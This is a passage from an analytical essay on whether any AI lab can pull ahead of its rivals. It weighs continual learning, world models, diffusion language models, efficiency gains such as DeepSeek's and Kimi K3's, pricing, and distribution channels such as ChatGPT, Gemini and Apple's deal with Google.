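| Its own, from experience | 10.3% | 16 | 3 |
| Its own, from instruction | 17.0% | 32 | 3 |
| Notes by Anthropic's Sonnet | 28.9% | 51 | 9 |

Mistral Large did much better with notes from a rival company's model than with its own. A customer could therefore let an expensive model learn the job and then pass its notes to a cheaper one, so the notes would make switching easier. The lab selling the expensive model could try to keep the notes on its own servers, but large customers would probably insist on owning them. This kind of learning is also still unreliable. With its own notes, Mistral Large solved many more tasks occasionally, but the number it solved every time did not rise.

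Customers would find it harder to take extra weights to another provider. Suppose Alder's model handles 60% of a customer's tasks at first, improves steadily to 80% over six months, and then levels off. Birch then offers a model that starts at 70% and would improve steadily to 90% over another six months. If the customer switches, it gets worse results than before for three months and needs another three to make up for them. By then, Alder may have a better model too.

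However, Alder has the same problem every time it replaces its own model. Extra weights trained for one model generally don't work with the next, so Alder would have to save the customer's experience and train on it again. With new models coming out every eight weeks or so, that could be expensive.

A network effect requires learning in the main weights, and its strength depends on how quickly the returns to experience diminish. Suppose every tenfold increase in experience adds 10 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Alder always has seven times as much experience as Birch. Alder will stay 8.5 points ahead, or about five months of progress at this year's pace, however long both keep learning. If each extra hour of experience instead added the same amount as the last, the gap would grow for as long as Alder had more customers.

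Main weights are also the easiest to distil. Once the model has learned a skill from thousands of accountants, it will use that skill for anybody who asks, including Birch. Its knowledge of one company's filing system would stay private, but wouldn't help any other customer.

Labs also need useful experience to learn from. Evans notes that 80% of ChatGPT users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day on average. A chat also often ends without any sign of whether the answer was right. A coding agent gets better feedback because its programs pass or fail their tests, but much of that work belongs to companies, which often forbid labs to train on their data.

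Continual learning could meet the first two conditions, because it could make a model much more useful at work and a rival can't learn how a particular customer operates by using more compute. It is less clear whether it would resist copying, because lessons that help every customer are easier to copy than lessons that help only one. I expect continual learning to make it considerably harder for customers to switch providers before it creates a network effect strong enough to end the race.

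### World models

A language model learns mainly to predict text. A world model learns to predict what will happen in an environment after an action:

next state = *f*(current state, action)

The state could be a video frame, a three-dimensional scene or a more abstract description. A robot with a good world model could simulate a thousand ways of picking up a cup, choose the one with the best predicted result, and replan after each movement. Other uses include explorable game worlds and safe practice environments for other AI systems.

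Some world models generate every pixel of the scene. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, prefers a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network turns what the system sees now into a list of numbers, and another predicts the list for what it will see next. During training, the system compares the predicted list with the one computed from what it actually sees next. Because it compares lists instead of pixels, the system can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. Training also has to prevent the first network from giving every scene the same list, because the predictions would then always be correct but contain no information about the scene.

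LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) covers a July talk in which LeCun explained why he considers large language models a dead end. *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026) describes late-May papers from LeCun's circle that supported the JEPA training target but also showed that current models are brittle.

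LeCun has also worked on making world models more adaptable. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes research by Wang, LeCun and two colleagues on what a robot should do when the lighting changes or an object is lighter than expected. Their world model adapts to such changes while it is planning, instead of relying only on what it learned in training.

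Several other companies are making similar bets:

- Odyssey raised $310 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.45 billion, according to Dotson (2026), in *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*. Its investors include Amazon and the investment arms of the chip companies Nvidia and AMD, as The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026) adds.
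- Emulate comes from researchers who worked on Genie, Google DeepMind's world model. In September it was in talks to raise up to $700 million, as Dina (2026), in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*, reported.
- World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded in 2024, builds models of three-dimensional spaces. On September 28, World Labs (2026) announced that it had agreed to join AMD, where Li will become chief scientist.

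World models could greatly improve robotics, where text is a poor guide to how objects move. So far they have helped much less with office work and programming, which bring in most of the frontier labs' revenue. A lab with a better world model might win the market for robots without affecting the race for the best general model.

Rivals also may not need world models to get the same abilities. Language models already train on images and video, and may learn enough about the physical world that way. LeCun thinks they won't. A robot that could do ordinary housework in an unfamiliar home would be good evidence for whichever approach produced it.

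The companies are trying to prevent copying by revealing very little. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report in which AMI Labs' Michael Rabbat said the company was in a "research and building phase" and had no product plans to discuss publicly. But a company that sells a product can't hide what it does, and people can take their knowledge elsewhere, as Emulate's founders did when they left Google. World Labs, by contrast, has promised to help build widely accessible open models at AMD.

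### Diffusion language models

Most language models write one token at a time, from left to right. A diffusion language model works on the whole answer at once. It starts with a row of blanks, guesses a token for each, keeps the guesses it is most confident about and tries the remaining blanks again. If it fills 16 blanks per round, it needs 16 rounds to write 256 tokens, while an ordinary model needs 256 steps.

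To train such a model, developers hide a random share *t* of the tokens in a text and have the model guess them:

loss = average of (1/*t*) × Σ −log *p*(hidden token | visible tokens)

The sum covers only the hidden tokens. A text with fewer hidden tokens contributes fewer terms, so dividing by *t* gives texts similar weight however many of their tokens are hidden. Because the model trains on texts with every share of tokens hidden, it learns to continue from any stage of a partly finished answer.

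Filling several blanks at once can cause mistakes. If a sentence could end with either "New York" or "San Francisco", the model might choose "New" for one blank and "Francisco" for the next. It can avoid this by filling fewer blanks per round, but this makes it slower. Each round also takes more calculation than one step of an ordinary model, so the saving is smaller than the reduction in the number of steps.

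The startup Inception released Mercury Coder, a commercial diffusion model, in February 2025 and reported speeds of over 1,000 tokens per second on standard Nvidia chips. The company raised $50 million that November. In May 2025, Google showed Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model that wrote nearly 1,500 tokens per second. It scored 89.6% on a simple coding test, close to the 90.2% scored by Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, but only 40.4% on graduate-level science questions, where Flash-Lite scored 56.5%.

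These results were an advance in speed more than in ability. Speed is valuable, especially for reasoning models, which could try more ideas in the same time. But a rival can also get speed by buying specialised chips, which can run ordinary language models at over 1,000 tokens per second. The method is also public. Researchers at Renmin University in Beijing and the Chinese company Ant Group published LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model with open weights, in February 2025, and Ant Group had released one with 100 billion parameters by the end of that year.

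Diffusion could still have a larger advantage. An ordinary model can't change a token it has already written, while some diffusion models can revise any part of their answer. If this led to much better planning or editing, rivals would find the gain harder to match with faster chips, but they could copy the method from the published work.

### Companies that start again

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. By April 2025 it had raised $3 billion, and investors valued it at $32 billion. In a podcast interview that November, Sutskever argued that models generalise far worse than people do, and that progress would again depend on new ideas as well as larger training runs. He also described a system that would learn on the job, like a quick student.

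Having no product protects Safe Superintelligence from distillation and gives rivals no proof that its methods work. But it also leaves the company with no customers to learn from and no revenue to pay for chips. When it releases something, other labs will learn what is possible, as they did from o1. Secrecy could still give it a longer head start, because it could be working on the next version by the time anybody saw the first.

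A new lab would also have to test its ideas at a large scale. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends as much on compute in about ten days as AMI Labs has raised, and in about a month as much as Safe Superintelligence had raised by April 2025. A small lab could get ahead before the others noticed if its new method works well with little compute. If the method needs a lot, the lab will have to join a larger company, as World Labs is doing, or raise much more money, which usually means showing investors enough of the method that competitors take an interest.

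## Efficiency breakthroughs

A lab that can't buy more chips than its rivals can try to get more out of the ones it has. It can reach the same capability with less computation in training, or use less computation to answer each request, which is called inference. The two savings often come together, because a smaller model that performs equally well costs less to train and to run. More efficient inference also lowers the cost of reinforcement learning, which consists largely of running the model.

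Cheaper training lets a company build a better model for the same money, while cheaper inference mainly raises its profit on each sale. If OpenAI had halved its inference costs during GPT-5's four months as its main model, its gross profit would have been about $4 billion instead of $1.8 billion, and it would have recovered GPT-5's research costs in under six months instead of about a year. In July 2026, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz reported that OpenAI had since cut its inference costs by 50%.

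### Effective compute

Researchers combine chips and training methods in one measure, effective compute:

*E* = *C* × *A*

Here *C* is training compute and *A* is how efficiently a lab uses it compared with a reference method. If *A* is 4, the lab needs a quarter of the calculations the reference method would need to reach the same capability.

Suppose Alder has 10 units of compute and Birch has 1. If Birch finds a method that makes its compute four times as efficient, Alder still has 2.5 times as much effective compute, as in the distillation example. But Alder can copy the method, which would give it the equivalent of 40 units to Birch's 4 and restore the tenfold gap. To overtake Alder, Birch would need a gain of more than tenfold and would have to keep the method secret.

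Between labs with similar amounts of compute, a much smaller efficiency gain is enough to take the lead. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds such gains, most of them equivalent to having about 1.2 times the compute, some about 2 times, and a very few about 10 times. But if every lab keeps finding them, they don't give any one lab much of an advantage.

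### Compute against "secret sauce"

The most direct test of whether some labs have better methods than others comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected the training compute and benchmark scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted this equation:

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *β*₀ + *β* log₁₀ *c* + *δ*ₜ + *ν*ⱼ + *ε*

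- *y* is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, after a correction for lucky guesses. The left-hand side turns the score into log-odds, which are 0 for a score of 50%, 0.85 for 70% and 2.2 for 90%.
- *β*₀ is a constant.
- *c* is training compute, and *β* is how much the log-odds rise when compute grows tenfold. The estimate is 0.79.
- *δ*ₜ depends on which of three periods the model came out in, and captures progress that all developers share.
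- *ν*ⱼ depends on the developer. This is the "secret sauce".
- *ε* is whatever remains, and belongs to the individual model.

Raising 10 to the power of an effect divided by 0.79 gives the equivalent multiple of compute. All else equal, models from the last period had log-odds 0.69 higher than those from the first, so shared progress was equivalent to using about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)).

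At the frontier, 80–90% of performance came from compute. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85% after using nearly 5,000 times as much compute. The rise of 2.5 in log-odds breaks down like this:

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
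| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |

The parts add up to slightly more than 2.5 because of rounding. Compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement, since GPT-4.5 was an inefficient model for its size.

In the equation, a threefold efficiency gain has the same effect as three times the compute, so it adds 0.79 × log₁₀ 3, or 0.38, to the log-odds. A model that would have scored 70% would then score about 77%. With ten times the compute, it would have scored 84%.

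The most efficient developers needed up to 61 times less compute than a typical small developer to reach the same score. The factor was 60.5 for Microsoft but only 2.3 for DeepSeek. Efficiency varied almost as much among models from a single developer, with a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

Microsoft's estimated 60-fold efficiency advantage did not make it a leader in the race. Its Phi models are small and learned largely from synthetic text, which may help them more on academic tests than in other work. By the same conversion, the two labs that now lead have similar estimates, with OpenAI about 10 times as efficient as a small developer and Anthropic about 9 times. The margins of error are nearly as large as the effects.

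Better methods had their largest effect below the frontier. The compute that a major developer needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell about 50-fold over the period, or about 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a company is unlikely to stay dominant without more compute than its rivals, and that proprietary methods mostly help developers make small, cheap models.

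The study has several weaknesses as a guide to late 2026. Its data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models. The main result rests on one benchmark, although a check on hard mathematics problems also found that compute mattered most at the frontier. The compute figures for several closed models, including some of the most important, are outside estimates. The formula for compute, 6 × parameters × training tokens, leaves out most reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its own training text. Labs now do much more reinforcement learning, so efficiency could matter more today than it did in these data.

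### How fast efficiency improves

Newer estimates cover more kinds of training but disagree widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50, including gains from better data and reinforcement learning. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about sixfold, from the research behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds much less when data and model size stay fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest figure. It measures how quickly the minimum compute needed to match an existing model falls.

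These rates determine how long a private efficiency gain would keep a company ahead. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have equal compute, and Alder becomes four times as efficient by discovering a method. If Birch never learns the method, it needs log 4 / log *g* years of ordinary progress to reach Alder's present level, where *g* is the factor by which efficiency grows each year.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Lead from a private fourfold gain |
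|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 35 months |
| Amodei | 4 times | 12 months |
| *From AGI to ASI* | 6 times | 9 months |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 7 months |
| MIRI | 60 times | 4 months |

The leads would be shorter if both labs were also buying chips. If compute quadrupled and efficiency rose tenfold each year, Alder's seven-month lead would shrink to four and a half months.

Most of these estimates depend on a few models whose compute is public, or on guesses about the rest. A cleaner comparison is between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released five years later. Both took about the same compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this amounts to an efficiency gain of two to five times a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that existing estimates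 still differ by a factor of ten.

Part of the disagreement is over how much data contributes. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Much of the gain probably comes from better training text, including text written by other models. That would make the gain easier to keep secret, because researchers who change jobs can remember an algorithm but not a dataset.

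*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of the inference needed to reach a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of cheaper chips and stronger competition, it estimates that better methods lower the price about threefold a year.

### Methods that favour the largest labs

Some methods save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, which the formula *E* = *C* × *A* misses because it treats efficiency as a fixed multiplier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

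Many smaller improvements, such as new ways to encode the position of each word, each raised efficiency by about the same factor at every scale tested. Multiplying their separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the gains overlapped, and a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient. A rival that lacks one improvement may therefore lose less than its separate gain suggests.

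Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2023 and could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times since the LSTM. The move to the transformer and a new balance between model size and training data made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The new balance came from a 2022 Google DeepMind paper on a model called Chinchilla.

The paper's largest test models had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is enormous. The estimated total gain was above 20,000 in an earlier version, so the result is sensitive to the details. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites similar evidence from two studies of mixture-of-experts models, a design that DeepSeek uses. One found a sevenfold saving and the other a twentyfold saving, and in both the saving grew with compute.

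Suppose two labs, Birch with 1 unit of compute and Alder with 10, adopt a new method that makes Birch twice as efficient and Alder four times as efficient. Birch now has 2 units of effective compute and Alder has 40. Alder's lead grows from tenfold to twentyfold, even if Birch invented the method.

This method would help a company that already had far more compute than anyone else. It wouldn't put OpenAI, Anthropic or Google ahead of the other two, because all three could use it at a similar scale. Such methods are also hard to hide from large rivals. Forethought points out that even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM in a modern training run, so a lab with enough chips would soon notice that the transformer worked.

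### DeepSeek's savings

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, became the best-known example of a lab achieving more with fewer resources. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes several methods that together made the model cheap to train and run.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each token, while an ordinary transformer uses all of them. Many of its layers contain small networks called experts and a router that scores each expert for the current token. Only the highest-scoring experts process the token, along with any that the developers have set to handle every token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations by the usual formula. Using every parameter for every token would have taken 18 times as many.

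Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others, and the chips that hold them, idle. To counter this, DeepSeek adds a small positive or negative number to each expert's score. After every training step, the system lowers that number for overloaded experts and raises it for the rest.

Another method compresses the model's attention memory. Attention is the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones. For every earlier token, each layer normally stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which take up a lot of memory in a long conversation. DeepSeek-V3 instead stores one much shorter list and reconstructs the keys and values from it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company's newer design needs only about 2% of the memory that a common design would need for a text of a million tokens.

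DeepSeek also did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the space of the usual 16-bit ones, and arranged the work so chips could calculate while exchanging data. For reinforcement learning it used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with others at the same problem. Older methods usually train a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt should do. GRPO doesn't need that network because it uses the group's average score instead.

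### What DeepSeek really spent

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in about two months. Full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked the chip-hour figure against known scaling laws, which predict about 2.5 million, so the reported figure is believable.

But this was only the cost of the final training run. DeepSeek's report says it excludes earlier research and experiments. Amodei cited unconfirmed reports that the company had 50,000 chips, worth around $1 billion, or about 180 times the cost of the run. Evans later put the amount DeepSeek had needed at $1.6 billion.

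Amodei also argued that V3 was no cheaper than people should have expected. Nine to 12 months before he wrote, Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars. If costs fall fourfold a year and V3 was about a factor of two behind Sonnet, then training V3 a year later would cost one-eighth as much. For example, if Sonnet had cost $40 million, V3 would cost $5 million.

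As a competitor and an advocate of tighter chip controls, Amodei had reasons to play down the achievement. His conclusion also depends on his guess about how fast costs were falling. If they were only halving each year, V3 would have been expected to cost $10 million, and DeepSeek did much better than that. Even so, DeepSeek published its methods, so the largest American labs soon had access to them.

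On January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Investors feared that if one lab could train a strong model on so few chips, other labs would buy fewer. Amodei called the fall baffling, since a lab that learns to use chips better has more reason to buy them. Later spending supports his view, as the four largest cloud companies invested far more in infrastructure in 2025 than in 2024.

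### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from July 2026, takes some of the same ideas further. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 experts, 16 of which handle each token, according to the company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts the number of parameters used per token at 104 billion, based on the released configuration.

K3 also changes how attention works. In 69 of its 93 layers, the model keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with every token, so their memory use doesn't grow as the text gets longer. The other 24 layers still have access to every earlier token. Another change lets each layer give different weights to the outputs of earlier layers, instead of adding them all up equally. Moonshot AI says these changes, together with better data and training, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, the company's model from a year earlier.

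Moonshot used this gain to build a larger model rather than a cheaper one of the same size. K2 had about 1 trillion parameters and used 32 billion per token. K3 is nearly three times as large and does more than three times as much computation per token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Input that the system has recently processed costs $0.30 per million tokens and makes up over 90% of the input in coding, which lowers the average input price there to about $0.57.

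Moonshot could not meet demand for K3. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch. Moonshot released the weights on July 27 (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*), which let other companies run the model on their own chips. This spreads the model much further than Moonshot could alone, but Moonshot must compete for customers with the companies that host it.

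Investors seem to have expected K3 to hurt other Chinese labs. Zhipu's shares fell 28% and MiniMax's fell 16% on the day of the launch, TMTPost reported in *Kimi K3发布后，最慌的不是英伟达*. In October Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index.

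### Cheap models and where the money goes

The models that have gained the most usage are much cheaper than K3. DeepSeek V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for GPT-5.5 (Minevich, 2026, *The AI 'death zone' is here*). On the OpenRouter marketplace, American models' share of tokens fell from roughly 70% to 30% in a year. The five most-used models there were already Chinese and open-weight when K3 came out (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*).

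Six models carried 80% of the tokens from OpenRouter's leading models in one week of August, according to Tunguz. They cost an average of $0.50 per million tokens, against $20 for Claude Fable 5, and reached about 77% of the best score on Artificial Analysis's index. OpenRouter's figures leave out the labs' direct sales, so the market as a whole has probably moved less toward cheaper models.

Spending has shifted much less than token use. Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens in the summer but roughly half of the spending, so customers paid about seven times as much per token for its models as for everyone else's.

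One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' requests. If that happens, closed labs would still collect about two-thirds of the money, assuming every request uses the same number of tokens and Tunguz's prices still apply. Out of every 100 million tokens, open models would process 95 million for $47.50, and closed models would process 5 million for $100.

This example depends on closed labs charging 40 times as much, which they can do only while their models do valuable work that the cheap ones can't. Many customers already choose cheaper models from the same lab. A month after its launch, Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of Anthropic tokens and 11% of Anthropic spending in data that Tunguz cites from the payments company Ramp.

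### Larger models or lower prices

Labs can use an efficiency gain to build a better model or pass it on to customers. Amodei expects them to build the better model, because greater capability is worth so much that any savings go into achieving it. K3 and DeepSeek both fit this pattern. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the efficient V4.1 model as a starting point for further scaling. American labs haven't used better methods to reduce their spending either. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

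If every lab uses its efficiency gains to build better models, the race continues. Suppose two rival labs both become three times as efficient and keep their budgets the same. Both get better models, but neither gets ahead. If one of them took the savings as profit instead, it would fall behind by a factor of three in effective compute.

When a lab makes inference cheaper, competition can turn the saving into lower prices. Suppose Alder charges $10 for work that costs it $7, and then halves its costs to $3.50. Until Birch copies the method, Alder makes $6.50 on each job instead of $3. Once Birch has it too, a price war might bring the price down to $5, and both would make $1.50. They would then have to sell twice as much to earn what they did before the breakthrough. Sales could grow that much, since people have found many new uses for AI as it has become cheaper, but neither lab would have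 an advantage over the other.

So far, lower prices have hurt the leaders' income without stopping its growth. Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter despite its price cuts, while K3 and its cheap competitors were spreading. Efficiency savings on models below the frontier have gone mostly to customers, while labs have mostly put the savings at the frontier into the next model.

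### When a gain could stay private

Open-weight labs give up most of their secrecy when they release a model, because anyone can inspect its design. A closed lab can hide more, especially about how it runs inference. A rival can copy a closed model's knowledge through distillation, which trains a new model on the original's answers, but those answers don't show how the lab produced them so cheaply. The rival could end up with a similar model that costs twice as much to run.

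A very low price, however, would reveal that Alder had found a cheaper method. Birch would start looking for it, just as labs did after they saw o1. Alder could instead keep its prices the same and use the extra profit to train its next model. Birch might then see only that Alder's models were improving quickly, and could attribute that to more chips.

Gains also last longer when they depend on many things, such as a carefully built dataset, software for a particular chip and years of small adjustments. Mertens and colleagues take the differences between developers as a sign that methods spread more slowly than people often assume. But their equation uses a single average for each developer over the whole period, so it can't show whether the same company stayed ahead or for how long.

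A closed lab with as much compute as its rivals would have the best chance of escaping the arms race if it found one of the rare tenfold efficiency gains Amodei describes. At Epoch AI's central estimate, such a gain would equal about a year of ordinary efficiency progress, roughly as long as GPT-4 stayed at the top. The lab would also have to keep the discovery secret for that year, while researchers changed jobs and equally large rivals ran their own experiments. To stay a year ahead after that, it would need another discovery or a way to keep the first one secret permanently.

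## Distribution channels

A company with a strong enough hold on customers may not need a better or cheaper model. Most people don't test several assistants and pick the best. They use the one that is already on their phone, in their search engine or in the software their employer bought. A distribution channel is any such route from a model to its users, and AI companies rely mainly on these:

- Default placement. A phone's assistant button or a browser's search box opens one company's product unless the user changes the setting.
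- Bundling. Google and Microsoft put their assistants into the email, document and spreadsheet programs that offices already pay for.
- Cloud platforms. A company that rents computing from Amazon can add Claude to the same contract, without approving a new supplier or going through another security review.
- Work tools. A coding agent is a program that reads, writes and tests code in a company's own files. Once a team has built its routines around one, replacing it takes effort.

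### When a customer switches

Customers switch supplier only when the gain is worth more than the switching cost:

gain per month × months the gain lasts > switching cost

Suppose a law firm uses Alder's model. Birch's new model would save it $10,000 more a month, but moving would cost $60,000 in retraining and rewritten instructions. Switching saves money only if Birch stays ahead for more than six months. Leads in AI are usually shorter than that, so the firm stays with Alder and waits for it to catch up. In a close race, even a modest switching cost lets a company keep customers like this one while it is behind, provided it doesn't stay far behind for long.

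A person can try a rival's free app in a minute or two, but many people never look for an alternative, so defaults still affect which product they use. In the US search case against Google, the judge found that Microsoft's Bing had about 80% of searches in Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, although Google handled about 90% of searches overall. Some Edge users presumably chose the browser because they like Microsoft's products, so the default doesn't explain the whole difference.

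Defaults have also failed. In 2014 Mozilla made Yahoo the default search engine in its Firefox browser in the United States. Many users changed it back to Google, and Mozilla ended the deal three years later. People seem to keep a default only when they can't see much difference between the products.

### Evans's case against ChatGPT's lead

In February 2026, ChatGPT had by far the largest audience of any chatbot. Evans argued in *How will OpenAI compete?* that this lead was fragile. Only 5% of its users paid, and most used it too little to notice how one model differed from another. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations was of little use to people who had few of them.

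Memory makes ChatGPT harder to leave, but it doesn't create a network effect, even for heavy users. Windows had one. Developers wrote programs for it because it had the most users, and people bought it because it had the most programs.

Evans compares chatbots to web browsers. Both consist of an input box and an output box, which leaves little room to differentiate products. Netscape had most of the browser market in the mid-1990s, until Microsoft bundled Internet Explorer with Windows. Evans saw Google and Meta using their existing products to distribute their chatbots in the same way. Meta AI was gaining users quickly even though people in the tech industry considered Llama 4, the model behind it, a fiasco.

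OpenAI hoped to build something more like Windows, with other companies' services running inside ChatGPT and a ChatGPT account connecting them. Evans doubts that those companies will cooperate. The grocery delivery company Instacart, for example, makes all its profits from ads, so it has little reason to become a service that a chatbot calls out of users' sight. A developer who does want to appear in ChatGPT can also appear in Gemini, and supporting both takes less work than making both an iPhone and an Android app.

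### The figures since February

ChatGPT has kept growing. In early December OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers. The second figure is about double the 50 million it gave in February, but Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, points out that the older number left out business plans. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* supplies the missing part, about 9 million business users, which allows a fairer comparison:

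| ChatGPT | February 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 900 million | 1.2 billion |
| Paying users, consumer and business | 59 million | 100 million |
| Share who pay | 6.6% | 8.3% |

The number of paying users therefore grew by about 70%, twice as fast as the total number of users. This is a real improvement on what Evans described, though eleven out of twelve users still pay nothing.

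The audience figures are somewhat unreliable. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, as a study by OpenAI acknowledges. This inflates the total more than the growth rate, provided OpenAI hasn't changed its method. OpenAI had wanted a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but was only about to reach that number in late July 2026, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026).

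The best public evidence on whether people keep using ChatGPT is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 study by OpenAI staff and academic economists that tracked users grouped by when they signed up. Among the earliest users, activity fell a little during 2023 and 2024, then rose to its highest level yet by mid-2025. The later rise suggests that ChatGPT's appeal to them was not just novelty.

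The study also put total use at 18 billion messages a week from 700 million people, or nearly four per person per day. This is consistent with Evans's figure that 80% of users sent fewer than three a day, because a minority of heavy users raises the average. Those heavy users probably include most paying users, and memory is most useful to them.

*The Warring States Period* interprets the same facts more optimistically. It argues that ChatGPT's memory already keeps users from leaving, so OpenAI can earn money from them through advertising. It predicts that a company with that kind of audience will be more secure than one that mostly sells tokens.

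But people can stay with ChatGPT and also use something else. The measurement firm Comscore estimated each assistant's share of the prompts that Americans sent to seven of them. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, gives the results:

| Assistant | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70% | 50% |
| Gemini | 17% | 30% |
| The other five | 13% | 20% |

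ChatGPT's share fell by 20 points in five months, but its number of prompts may not have fallen. If Americans sent 40% more prompts in June than in January, ChatGPT handled as many as before. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because Comscore did not publish its panel sizes or margins of error, but the direction fits Evans's argument well.

A third of ChatGPT's lost share went to assistants other than Gemini, including Claude, which isn't the default on any major phone or search engine. Distribution can't explain that part of the loss.

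The browser comparison is also imperfect because Microsoft could give Internet Explorer to another hundred million people for almost nothing, while every chatbot answer costs money to produce. In October, Google restricted free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite, the weakest of the three models previously available to them. Google gave no reason, but inference costs are the obvious explanation. A company with a huge free audience has to choose between giving it better service and keeping costs down.

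### Phones, search and social apps

Google has the widest set of channels. Its Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in the third quarter of 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier. ChatGPT's audience is still larger, and the gap is wider than it looks because ChatGPT reports a weekly total, which excludes people who didn't use ChatGPT that week. Google doesn't report how many people use Gemini daily or pay for it.

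Search matters more to Google's finances, and chatbots haven't damaged it so far. Revenue from search and related services rose 12% in the third quarter, and queries grew at their fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). DoNews' *ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿，搜索量达谷歌五分之一* reported that Adam Fry, who runs consumer products at OpenAI, put ChatGPT's searches at about a fifth of Google's in early November. That count covers only questions that made ChatGPT look something up on the web. Both kinds of search seem to be growing, which suggests that people aren't simply moving from one to the other.

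Google plans to put agents into Search so that people can make bookings and purchases there. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, says the company will build the features first and work out how to make money from them later.

Apple controls another large channel, with about 2.5 billion active devices, but its own models are far from the frontier. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's models on Gemini, including those behind a more personalised Siri. Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year.

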